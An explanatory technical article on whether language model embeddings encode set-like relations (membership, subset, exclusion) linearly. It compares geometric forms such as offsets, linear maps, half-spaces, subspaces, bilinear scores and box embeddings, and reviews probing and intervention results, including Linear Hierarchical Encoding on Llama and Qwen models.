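# Linear representations of set-like relations in language model embeddings

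## What are set-like relations, and where in a language model would they be found?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text from the tokens before it. Each token enters the network as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The network's layers transform these vectors, and the model then compares vectors to make its prediction. Researchers often study the geometry of these vectors to find out what a model has learned. Much of that work starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes this hypothesis as the informal idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in its vector space.

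Set-like relations are membership, subset and exclusion among the things that words name. A model that completes "A sparrow is a kind of" with "bird" has learned something about these relations from its training text. The correct completion does not show whether the relation has a regular form in the model's embedding vectors, or whether that form is linear.

### Membership, subset and exclusion

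Let Tweety be one particular sparrow. A set is a collection of objects, its members, and Pettigrew (2012), in *Basic set theory*, defines subset through membership: x is a subset of y if all members of x are also members of y. With "bird" standing for the set of all birds, the running example is:

Tweety ∈ sparrow (membership)
sparrow ⊆ bird ⊆ animal (subset)
bird ∩ fish = ∅ (exclusion: nothing is both)

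Formal semanticists interpret nouns the same way. In *A vector logic for extensional formal semantics* (2024), for example, the meaning of "cat" is the set of all cats, and applying a predicate to something means placing it in a set.

The relations are only set-like because a word's meaning is more than the set of things it applies to. Two sets with the same members are the same set, and Pettigrew notes that this separates sets from properties and concepts. If every bird except the sparrows died out, the set of birds would equal the set of sparrows, but "bird" and "sparrow" would still differ in meaning, so there would be good reason to expect their vectors in a model to differ too.

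Subset is transitive. Since sparrows are birds and birds are animals, sparrows are also animals. Every set is a subset of itself, but the proper subset relation, written ⊂, excludes this case, which makes it asymmetric. For example, every sparrow is a bird but some birds are not sparrows, so the set of birds is not a subset of the set of sparrows. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) test language models on the proper subset relation in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*.

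Unlike the subset relation, membership is not transitive. Tweety is a member of the set of sparrows, and sparrow is a member of the set of bird species, but Tweety is not a species. Membership followed by subset does give membership: Tweety is a sparrow, and a sparrow is a bird, so Tweety is a bird. English uses "is a" for both relations. A vector code that also treated them as the same would answer most everyday questions correctly but make mistakes about species.

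Exclusion is symmetric but not transitive. No sparrow is a fish and no fish is a bird, yet sparrows are birds. Subsets and members inherit exclusion, so if no bird is a fish, then no sparrow is a fish, and neither is Tweety. Exclusion is also stronger than a lack of inclusion. Neither "pet" nor "bird" contains the other, but Tweety may be both. MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* therefore adds exclusion as a separate relation to an inference method that earlier work had built on containment.

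### How datasets stand in for the relations

Nobody trains a probe on sets. Researchers use word pairs, and the pairs only approximate the relations.

| Relation | Example | Does it chain? | Does it hold in reverse? | Usual stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Tweety is a sparrow | No | No | Instance-of pairs |
| Subset | Every sparrow is a bird | Yes | Only if the sets are equal | Hypernym pairs |
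| Exclusion | No bird is a fish | No | Always | Sibling categories, antonyms |
| Part-whole (not set-like) | Osaka is part of Japan | Only within one kind of part | No | "Part of" pairs |

Most hypernym pairs, which match a broader word such as "animal" (the hypernym) with a narrower one such as "bird" (the hyponym), come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into "synsets" and links these in a hierarchy. *WordNet Nouns* (Miller and Hristea, 2006) explains that early versions coded "A heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman" the same way, although the first is about a class and the second is about a person. Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 synsets by hand and agreed to tag 7,671 as instances, and WordNet has distinguished instances from classes since version 2.1. The distinction is not always clear. For example, they disagreed over whether the Bible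 is an instance of a sacred text or a class that includes the King James and other versions.

Park and colleagues use WordNet to build sets of words, which are easy to misread as sets of things. For each category w, they collect the set Y(w) of tokens that have the attribute, so Y(mammal) contains " dog" and " Tiger". They call z subordinate to w if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w). The word "sparrow" belongs to Y(bird) because every sparrow is a bird, which is a subset relation among the things themselves. Its membership does not represent facts about individuals like Tweety. The method also needs many words per category. A cut-off of 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma, Google's open model, left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets, which are unlikely to include a category as narrow as sparrow.

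There is no equally standard resource for exclusion. Sibling categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish under animal, usually work for biology but work less well for people. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy that lists athlete and scientist side by side under worker and gives each entry a single parent, but a person can be both an athlete and a scientist. Antonyms are unrepresentative because they are mostly pairs of closely related words with one contrast between them, whereas the words in a typical exclusive pair, such as sparrow and teaspoon, are not closely related and differ in many ways.

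### Why Osaka is not a subset of Japan

Papers on hierarchy often write ⊂ for part-whole relations too. Sakata and colleagues use it for part-whole relations between regions ("Japan ⊂ Eastern Asia ⊂ Asia"), an individual's membership in a category ("Babe Ruth ⊂ Baseball Player"), and subset relations between kinds ("Dolphin ⊂ Cetacea"). In the chain "Lionel Messi ⊂ Soccer player ⊂ Athlete", the first link is membership and the second is subset.

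The notation is partly justified because, if a region is a set of points on a map, the points of Osaka are a subset of the points of Japan. Regional containment is also transitive and asymmetric, like the proper subset relation. But the words name places, and Osaka is not a kind of Japan. In WordNet's terms, it is an instance of a city. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, 1987) describes six kinds of part-whole relation, including one between place and area (the Everglades and Florida), and distinguishes all six from class inclusion.

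The logic also differs outside geography. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, give the standard counterexample to transitivity: a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but it is odd to call the branch part of the forest. The chain mixes two relations, because the branch is a component of the tree and the tree is a member of the forest. Proietti and Lenci also point out that "part of" is ambiguous, since people can say "The dog is part of the mammals" to mean that dogs belong to a class.

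So a result on places is evidence about places until someone shows that it holds for other domains. The data of Sakata and colleagues have 27,971 entries at the lowest level of the location hierarchy and 461 at the lowest level for organisms, the domain closest to sparrows and birds. They report most scores by domain, so a reader can find the scores for the relation at issue, but any average across domains mixes different relations.

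### Three kinds of vector

Suppose that a model reads "A sparrow is a kind of". It first looks up a token embedding for each token, a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. The layers then update a vector at each position, using information from earlier positions as they go, and the vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. At the end the model compares the last hidden state with the unembedding vector of every token in its vocabulary. If λ(x) is that hidden state for the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, the probability of y as the next token is

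P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The token "bird" wins if its unembedding vector has the largest inner product with the hidden state.

Token embeddings and unembedding vectors give each token one fixed vector, much as older static word vectors such as GloVe give each word one vector outside any language model. This makes their geometry convenient to study, but the bat in a cave and the bat in a baseball game get the same vector, and a name of several tokens has no single vector. Sakata and colleagues give this as a reason to use hidden states, and they represent "Babe Ruth" by the hidden state at its last token. A hidden state depends on the prompt and the layer, so the researcher has to choose both. A finding about token embeddings, unembedding vectors or hidden states may not hold for the other two. For example, neat geometry among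 unembedding vectors shows how the model's possible answers relate to each other, but it doesn't directly show how the model processes the word "sparrow" in its input.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that is linear in the model's vectors. To build one for "bird", a researcher labels many nouns as bird or not, takes each noun's vector h, and fits a weight vector w so that the inner product w·h is high for the birds and low for the rest. If the probe also correctly classifies words that were not in its training data, the label is linearly recoverable from the vectors.

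Embedding spaces in language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* that a mapping fitted in high dimensions can find structure that is not there. To guard against this, Park and colleagues fit on 70% of a category's words and test on the other 30%. They also repeat the procedure after randomly shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words, to check that the method does not find categories in noise.

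Even a sound probe only shows that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change a vector during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Sakata and colleagues take the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract a vector for "part of France" from the hidden state at "Paris", add one for "part of Germany", and count a success if Germany becomes more probable than France. Their causality score is the share of successes. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this kind of edit made Japan more probable than India for the town of Silvassa, but did not make "tennis player" more probable than "basketball player" for LeBron James.

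The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. For organisms in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the linear read-out found the right parent in 80% of cases, while the intervention worked in 12%. The low figure may mean that the model makes little use of the direction, or that the edit was too weak or made in the wrong place. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

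"Language models represent hierarchies linearly" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is regularly taken as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a category such as "bird" has a direction, meaning a vector whose inner product with a word's vector is high if the word names a kind of bird. In Park and colleagues' idealised version, this inner product is exactly the same for every bird word and zero for every other word. They require equal values for bird words because if "sparrow" scored higher than "eagle", pushing the model towards birds would also push it towards sparrows over eagles. They expect real models to satisfy this only approximately.

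A stronger claim is that the arrangement of category vectors mirrors inclusion, so that one could tell from the vectors for bird, fish and animal alone that animal contains the other two. A model could have a good direction for each category and still arrange those directions at random. Park and colleagues prove a theorem about arrangement, which ties hierarchy to right angles between certain vectors. Work outside set-like relations shows that two domains can have similar arrangements even when their directions differ. Cowley and colleagues compared steps between water words (icy water to boiling water) with the matching steps between temperatures (1 °C to 100 °C) in a small Gemma model. The matching steps were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.07. But the pattern of similarities among the steps had a rank correlation of 0.62 across the two domains, compared with an average of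 0.31 for random pairings.

The strongest claim is that embeddings encode the relation itself, so that a single rule can take the vectors of any two words and determine whether the first names a subset of the second, even for pairs not used to fit the rule. A probe that recognises unseen birds does not establish this, because it has only generalised to new members of a category it was trained on and cannot determine whether a trout is a fish. Proietti and Lenci report a similar limit for part-whole relations, where the parts of a given class lie in coherent subspaces but the embeddings do not seem to encode part-whole in general.

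How strong this last claim is also depends on what "linear" means for a pair. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, offer an exact definition: a relation is linearly encoded if there are two matrices L and R such that Le₁ + Re₂ = 0 for the vectors e₁ and e₂ of a pair if and only if the pair is related. This is a natural definition, but it cannot fit subset. Sparrow–bird, sparrow–animal and fish–animal are all related pairs, so

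L·sparrow + R·bird = 0
L·sparrow + R·animal = 0
L·fish + R·animal = 0.

The last two lines give L·fish = L·sparrow. Substituting this into the first line gives L·fish + R·bird = 0, which would mean that every fish is a bird. No choice of vectors avoids this problem.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measure how closely a relation fits the definition, with zero error meaning a perfect fit. Across GloVe and two neural models, the error is above 1 for part-whole pairs and about 0.33 for binary antonyms. They attribute the difference to many-to-many pairings, and the derivation above suggests why these raise the error so much. They also measure the error on the same pairs they used to fit the matrices, so even a low value would not show that there is a code that works for unseen pairs.

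### Sets in the weights and sets in the prompt

The categories discussed so far are ones that the model learned in training and stores in its weights. A prompt can also create a set, as in "The box holds a key, a stamp and a pear. Is the stamp in the box?" Nothing in the weights links stamps to this box, so the model has to get the answer from earlier positions in the text. Any trace of the set can therefore only be in the hidden states, because the token embedding and the unembedding vector of "stamp" are the same with or without the box. A model might handle such lists well but have muddled knowledge of birds, or the reverse. Questions about listed sets also have their own problems of wording and format.

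Shaki and colleagues store new facts in a model's embeddings. They add new tokens to the model, freeze all other parameters, and train only the new tokens' embeddings on statements such as v₁ ⊂ v₂ and v₂ ⊂ v₃. They then ask about v₁ and v₃ without repeating the statements in the prompt, whereas with in-context learning the prompt contains every statement needed for the answer. Unlike "sparrow" and "bird", the invented tokens have no associations from the model's original training text.

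## Which geometric arrangements can express membership, subset and exclusion?

Some geometric forms cannot represent "is a subset of" for any choice of vectors. A probe built on such a form can at best approximate the relation. The table shows how each form expresses "a sparrow is a bird" as a condition on vectors, with each word standing for its vector.

| Form | Condition for "a sparrow is a bird" | Subset | Exclusion |
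|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | sparrow + r = bird | Impossible | Impossible |
| Linear map | M·sparrow = bird | One parent per word | One partner per word |
| Half-space | w·sparrow ≥ b, with w and b for "bird" | Branching only among the actual words | Two categories, or more among the actual words |
| Subspace | sparrow lies in the subspace for "bird" | Possible | Possible as perpendicularity |
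| Bilinear score | sparrowᵀ W bird > t | Possible, but transitivity not guaranteed | Possible |
| Coordinate-wise order | Each coordinate of sparrow ≥ that of bird | Possible, transitivity guaranteed | Impossible |

### A fixed offset

The simplest proposal is a single vector r that leads from every word to its category. TransE, a method for embedding databases of facts, uses this form. If the relation is transitive, the offset has to satisfy

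sparrow + r = bird
bird + r = animal
sparrow + r = animal.

Two steps then equal one step, so r + r = r. This means r = 0, and all three words have the same vector.

One could give up transitivity and use r only for direct steps. With sparrow at (0, 0) and r = (1, 0), bird is at (1, 0) and animal is two steps away at (2, 0). But eagle + r = bird then gives eagle the same vector as sparrow. *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) derives the general rule that words sharing a category must have equal vectors, and so must categories sharing a word. A relation that holds in both directions, such as exclusion, also forces r = 0, because bird + r = fish and fish + r = bird give 2r = 0. This rules out exclusion, since bird and fish would have the same vector.

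TransE requires only approximate equality. *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2020) lists the same failures but reports that TransE had competitive accuracy in earlier experiments. A decent score for an offset model is therefore not evidence that the relation is an offset.

A single direction can encode how general a word is, but not which words it covers. Suppose broader words always score higher along a direction w, so that w·bird > w·sparrow. This comparison is transitive and asymmetric, as subset should be, but it places every word on one line. If sparrow scores 1, bird 2 and animal 3, then any score above 1 for fish would make sparrows a kind of fish.

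### A linear map

A matrix M can do something that an offset cannot, which is to send different vectors to the same place. Take the map M(a, b, c) = (b, c, 0) and these six words:

sparrow = (0, 0, 1), eagle = (1, 0, 1), trout = (0, 1, 1)
bird = (0, 1, 0), fish = (1, 1, 0), animal = (1, 0, 0)

M maps sparrow and eagle to bird, trout to fish, and bird and fish to animal. Applying M twice maps trout to animal, so applying M repeatedly recovers the indirect relations. All six words have separate vectors.

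The map M works because sparrow and eagle differ by (1, 0, 0), which M sends to zero. For the same reason, no map N can undo M. A map gives one output for each input, so N·bird cannot equal both sparrow and eagle, and fitting N by least squares would push N·bird toward the average of the birds. A single map also cannot give a word two parents, so if Tweety is both a pet and a bird, M·Tweety can equal only one of them. Nor can a single map represent exclusion, because it would have to send "bird" to "fish", "mammal" and "teaspoon" at once.

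The previous section's argument against the condition Le₁ + Re₂ = 0 showed that transforming both words before comparing them does not help much. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019) gives a general version of this argument, which it credits to Kazemi and Poole. In TransE and four of its variants, if a relation holds between one word and every category in a group, and also between a second word and any one of those categories, then it must hold between the second word and all of them.

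### Half-spaces

A concept direction w and a threshold b define a half-space, w·x ≥ b, that can contain any number of words. A linear probe for "bird" learns such a half-space, which is enough to represent which words belong to the category. Problems arise when the half-spaces of different categories must also represent subset and exclusion.

If the half-space for "bird" is x₁ ≥ 1 and the one for "animal" is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the point (2, −5) counts as a bird but not as an animal. Such points exist whenever the two normals (the vectors w) point in different directions, because the animal score can then be arbitrarily low within the bird half-space. So one half-space contains another only if their normals point the same way and the narrower category has the stricter threshold, as with x₁ ≥ 2 inside x₁ ≥ 1.

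The same argument applies to disjoint sets. If no bird is a fish, the bird half-space lies inside the complement of the fish half-space, and taking the complement reverses the normal. The normals for "bird" and "fish" must therefore point in exactly opposite directions, as in x₁ ≥ 1 and −x₁ ≥ 1.

These conditions rule out even small hierarchies. If "animal" contains both "bird" and "fish", all three normals point the same way, so either "bird" contains "fish" or "fish" contains "bird". Nor can "bird", "fish" and "mammal" all be mutually exclusive, because the normals for "bird" and "fish" would point in opposite directions and the normal for "mammal" can't be opposite to both.

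One way out is to require containment only at the points where there are words. For example, let the conditions be

bird: x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1
fish: x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1
animal: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2

with sparrow at (3, 1), trout at (1, 3) and teaspoon at (0, 0). Every fact comes out right. The point (0, −5) would still be a bird that is not an animal, but no word is there. Containment is then a claim about where a model places its words, and it is easy to satisfy by accident. In d dimensions, a half-space can separate any subset of d + 1 points from the rest, provided the points are in general position. With a few thousand dimensions, half-spaces fitted to a thousand random vectors could reproduce a perfect hierarchy, so held-out words are essential here.

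The other option is to define categories as intersections of half-spaces. If "animal" is the region where x₁ ≥ 1, then "bird" can be the region where x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1, and "fish" the region where x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ −1. Both lie inside "animal" and do not overlap. Each boundary is linear, but "bird" no longer corresponds to a single direction.

### Subspaces and soft set operations

*Subspace Representations for Soft Set Operations and Sentence Similarities* (Ishibashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) represents a set of words by the subspace that their vectors span, which contains every vector you can make by scaling and adding them. A word belongs to the set if its vector lies in the subspace. If sparrow is (1, 0, 0) and eagle is (0, 1, 0), the subspace for "bird" is the plane where the third coordinate is 0. A robin at (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies in it, and a trout at (0, 0.6, 0.8) does not.

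Real word vectors almost never lie exactly in such a plane, so Ishibashi and colleagues also define graded membership as the cosine of the smallest angle between the word's vector and the subspace. For a vector of length 1, this equals the length of its projection onto the subspace. The robin scores 1, the trout scores 0.6, and a vector perpendicular to the plane scores 0.

They take the other operations from quantum logic, a system that physicists developed for statements about quantum measurements:

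- The complement of a set is the subspace of all vectors perpendicular to every vector in the original subspace.
- The union of two sets is the subspace of all sums of a vector from one and a vector from the other.
- The intersection contains the vectors that lie in both subspaces.

One set is a subset of another if its subspace lies inside the other's, and this relation is transitive. Several familiar laws also hold, including the law that the complement of a complement is the original set.

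The distributive law does not hold. The union of the sparrow line and the eagle line is the whole plane, which contains the robin although neither line does. So "robin and (sparrow or eagle)" gives the robin line, while "(robin and sparrow) or (robin and eagle)" gives only the zero vector. But the method is useful because a union can contain vectors that neither of its parts contains, which is how two example birds produced a category that includes a third.

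Exclusion is harder to define. Requiring two subspaces to share only the zero vector is far too weak, because in a 300-dimensional space two subspaces spanned by five words each will almost always meet that condition, even for overlapping categories such as "pet" and "bird". Requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular would mean that every bird vector must have a cosine of exactly zero with every fish vector, even though birds and fish have a lot in common. *Learning Visual-Semantic Subspace Representations* (2024) shows that when the basic vectors are all perpendicular, subspaces behave exactly like ordinary sets, with implication as inclusion, but a 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 such vectors. Broad categories are a further problem, because 300 linearly independent animal words would span the entire space, and "teaspoon" would then count as an animal.

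Ishibashi and colleagues tested the scheme on pretrained static vectors without further training. They took 100 sets of 50 words, built a subspace from five words of each, and ranked a vocabulary of about 17,000 words by graded membership. They then counted how many of the set's other words ranked near the top. With GloVe vectors, 35.7% of those words were in the top 100, compared with 30.9% for a method based on fuzzy sets. With word2vec, another family of static vectors, the subspace method found 29.7% and a plain nearest-neighbour search 28.1%. The advantage over fuzzy sets was larger for combined sets. On GloVe, the subspace method reached 24.4% for unions and 44.2% for intersections, compared with 5.4% and 32.5% for fuzzy sets.

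The sets came from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. One set includes "daily", "news" and "paper", which share a subject but are not members of one category. The results therefore show that subspaces capture topical relatedness somewhat better than the alternatives, but they do not test membership in a category. The retrieval test also left out complements. In a separate test on hidden states from BERT, an older language model, using subspaces raised the average correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.506 to 0.526, the same score as averaging the word vectors of each sentence.

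### Bilinear scores

A bilinear score takes two vectors and a matrix: s(x, y) = xᵀWy. Suppose that sparrow, bird and animal are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The score of a pair is then a single entry of W, with the row given by the narrower word and the column by the broader one:

| | sparrow | bird | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **sparrow** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **bird** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **animal** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

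The score xᵀWy, where x and y are the embeddings of two words, can depend on their order. For example, it can be 1 for sparrow–bird and 0 for bird–sparrow. Every W is the sum of a symmetric part, (W + Wᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (W − Wᵀ)/2. The symmetric part contributes the same amount in both orders, which suits exclusion because exclusion holds in both directions. The antisymmetric part's contribution changes sign when the words are swapped, so it accounts for the whole difference between the scores for "every sparrow is a bird" and "every bird is a sparrow".

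A bilinear score need not be transitive. If the entry for sparrow–animal changes to 0, the score still accepts sparrow–bird and bird–animal but rejects sparrow–animal. A bilinear score can also produce a cycle. In two dimensions, let s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, and take a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 2) and c = (−1, −2). Then s(a, b) = 2, s(b, c) = 4 and s(c, a) = 2, so a is below b, b is below c, and c is below a.

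A bilinear form does not enforce transitivity, so researchers have to test for it. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) train their bilinear probes only on direct pairs such as robin–bird, then test them on indirect pairs such as robin–animal. They also note that for a fixed word x, the score equals (Wᵀx)·y, so each word has its own half-space, with normal Wᵀx, in which its categories should lie.

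According to Cao and colleagues, earlier probes mostly subtracted one vector of a pair from the other or joined the two end to end. A linear probe on joined vectors computes a·x + c·y, which is much weaker than a bilinear score. Suppose it accepts sparrow–bird and trout–fish. Their scores have the same sum as those of sparrow–fish and trout–bird, because each word appears once in the same position in both sets of pairs. At least one of the false pairs must therefore also reach the threshold. The probe can learn that "bird" and "fish" look like categories, but not which words belong to which. A linear probe on the difference, w·(y − x), is a special case with the same weakness. A bilinear score avoids this weakness by multiplying the two vectors together. A nonlinear classifier, which several of the earlier studies used, can also avoid it.

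### Coordinate-wise order, and boxes

The remaining form, order embeddings, has transitivity built in. In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015), x is below y if every coordinate of x is at least as large as the same coordinate of y. Let animal = (1, 1), bird = (3, 1), fish = (1, 3) and sparrow = (4, 1). Sparrow is below bird and bird is below animal, so sparrow must be below animal, while neither bird nor fish is below the other. The region for "bird" is where x₁ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≥ 1. Because such regions are intersections of half-spaces, two of them can lie inside a third without either containing the other, which is impossible with single half-spaces.

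Vendrov and colleagues trained a 50-dimensional vector for each WordNet concept, with a penalty of ‖max(0, y − x)‖² whenever a pair broke the order. The vectors reached 90.6% accuracy on 4,000 held-out hypernym pairs and an equal number of corrupted ones. A version with a bilinear score reached 86.3%, below the 88.2% achieved by applying transitivity to the known pairs.

Order embeddings have no way to express exclusion. The bird region and the fish region both contain (3, 3) and everything beyond it, and any two regions of this kind overlap in the same way. Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, prove a consequence for models that read such regions as probabilities: learning that something is a plant can never make it less likely to be a dog. Their solution is to give each region an upper limit as well, which turns it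 into a box:

| Category | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Bird | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Fish | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Pet | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |

The boxes for "bird" and "fish" lie inside the box for "animal" and do not touch, while the box for "pet" overlaps both. Boxes can therefore represent exclusion separately from a lack of inclusion, although the complement of a box is not a box. Vilnis and colleagues trained with random non-hypernym pairs as negative examples and had to stop these from shrinking the boxes, because otherwise unrelated concepts became artificially disjoint. Their accuracy on the WordNet test was 92.2%.

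A geometry with transitive inclusion does not guarantee transitive predictions. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025) train a subspace for each concept. They measure whether one subspace is included in another by dividing their overlap by the dimension of the first. A sparrow line inside a bird plane scores 1, and the reverse scores 1/2. When trained only on direct WordNet links and tested on indirect ones, the subspaces had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53.4%, compared with 43.0% for order embeddings with far fewer dimensions. The errors probably occur because training achieves inclusion only approximately, and small violations add up over several links. For example, if a coordinate in an order embedding is one unit short at each of two steps, the penalty is 1 for each step but 4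 for the whole chain, because the shortfall is squared.

In all of these systems, researchers chose the geometry and trained the vectors to fit it. *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026) trains each subclass box to lie inside its superclass box. Vendrov and colleagues' WordNet vectors come from the hierarchy alone, not from text, so their success does not show that a model trained to predict the next token arranges its vectors this way. The coordinate axes of an ordinary model also have no agreed meaning. A researcher looking for this order would first have to find directions w₁, …, wₙ and then check that sparrow scores at least as high as bird on every one, much as concept lattices compare categories by their lists of attributes.

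## Can a member's category be recovered by a linear map?

A linear map can send many words to the same category, so a language model could in principle get from "sparrow" to "bird", or from "Cairo" to "Egypt", with one matrix. Sakata and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether models do this. Their method builds on two earlier ones developed for facts in general.

### From a linear map to a concept direction

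When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", its layers turn the hidden state s at "Davis" into the final hidden state o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". This computation, o = F(s), is not linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used this fact to extract a linear map from the model itself. Near a subject s₀,

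F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

W is the Jacobian of F, a matrix that gives how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for each of eight examples of a relation and averaged them. They call the resulting linear relational map a linear relational embedding, after a scheme Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2001. It does not have to be trained on labels.

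"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tests whether a linear map, Ws + b, can recover the model's answer from the subject's hidden state s. It covers 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most new subjects. Adding only a fixed offset to s worked less well, as did applying the map to the subject's token embedding. The latter result suggests that the early layers first have to add information about the subject. Some relations had no usable map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. A model can therefore answer correctly about a relation without encoding it in this linear form.

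Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the map in reverse to find a direction for the concept "located in France". They computed W†(o − b), where o is the vector for "France" and W† is a pseudo-inverse of W, then averaged over examples and scaled the result to length 1. This direction should have a high inner product with "Paris" and a lower one with "Tokyo".

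W has no true inverse, because no map can send France to both Paris and Lyon. The small example from the previous section shows what a pseudo-inverse does instead. The map M(a, b, c) = (b, c, 0) sent sparrow (0, 0, 1) and eagle (1, 0, 1) to bird (0, 1, 0), and trout (0, 1, 1) to fish (1, 1, 0). Its pseudo-inverse is M†(a, b, c) = (0, a, b), so

M†·bird = (0, 0, 1)
M†·fish = (0, 1, 1), or about (0, 0.71, 0.71) at length 1.

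Sparrow and eagle both score 1 for bird and 0.71 for fish, while trout scores 1 for bird and 1.41 for fish, so all three end up in the right category. The pseudo-inverse gives a direction on which the birds all score the same, rather than a list of birds, because M discards the difference between sparrow and eagle.

In practice, W shrinks most directions of the hidden state almost to nothing, so a full inverse would magnify those directions, along with any noise. Chanin and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest directions. On Llama 2 7B, keeping about 200 of the 4,096 directions worked best. The method reached an accuracy of 0.81 and a causality score of 0.78 across the relations, compared with 0.73 and 0.69 for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear probe, and 0.70 and 0.55 for averaging the subjects' hidden states. On GPT-J, the improvement over the SVM was statistically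 significant for causality but not for accuracy.

When Chanin and colleagues estimated W and b from a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if the example came from a different category and 0.31 if it came from the same one. They do not know why, but the formula suggests a reason. With one example, b = o − Ws, so W†(o − b) reduces to W†Ws, and the direction for "located in France" is just a projection of one French city's vector.

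### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

Sakata and colleagues apply this method to hierarchies, with a separate map for each domain and each depth. They call the resulting collection of concept directions Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). For Cairo in Llama 3.1 8B, it works as follows:

1. Take eight pairs of a city and its country. For each pair, s is the hidden state at the city's last token after layer 12, and o is the mean hidden state over the country's tokens at layer 21. Average the Jacobians and offsets to get W and b.
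2. For every candidate country, average W†(o − b) over the pairs with that country, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction v for each country.
3. Take the hidden state a at "Cairo" and choose the country with the largest inner product v·a.

The answer is Egypt. A second map, from countries to regions, takes Egypt to Northern Africa, and a third takes Northern Africa to Africa.

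The three steps are separate decisions. For the Chinese city of Leping, the first step wrongly gives India, but the later steps still count as correct for Eastern Asia and Asia. The method never compares Cairo directly with Africa, so a correct chain does not show that the model's geometry is transitive.

The inner product in step 3 is proportional to aᵀW†(o − b), a bilinear score of the child's and parent's vectors. Its matrix comes from the model's own computation, whereas an ordinary bilinear probe learns its matrix from labels. The method can also handle new categories, because the same W† can turn any country's vector into a direction. Sakata and colleagues test this by splitting each hierarchy just below the root. For places, they estimate the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test them on Asia and Africa. This is harder than recognising unseen birds after training on other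 birds.

For interventions, they change the hidden state h at the child's last token at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old),

where β sets the strength of the edit.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over depths and over five random draws of the training examples.

| Domain | Accuracy: averaging | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: LHE | Causality: averaging | Causality: SVM | Causality: LHE |
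|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

LHE has the highest score in every domain, even though the SVM's training set included some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues added that data because an SVM cannot predict a label it has never seen. Averaging rarely produces a successful intervention outside the places domain, with causality scores of 0.18 or less in the other four domains.

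The other models are Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Size did not improve the scores. On the items all four models knew, the smallest model scored best for organisms, with 0.90 for accuracy and 0.65 for causality. No model scored above 0.19 for causality on research topics. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear. But a different prompt format raised that model's causality score for organisms from 0.12 to 0.47, so the low score is partly due to the prompt.

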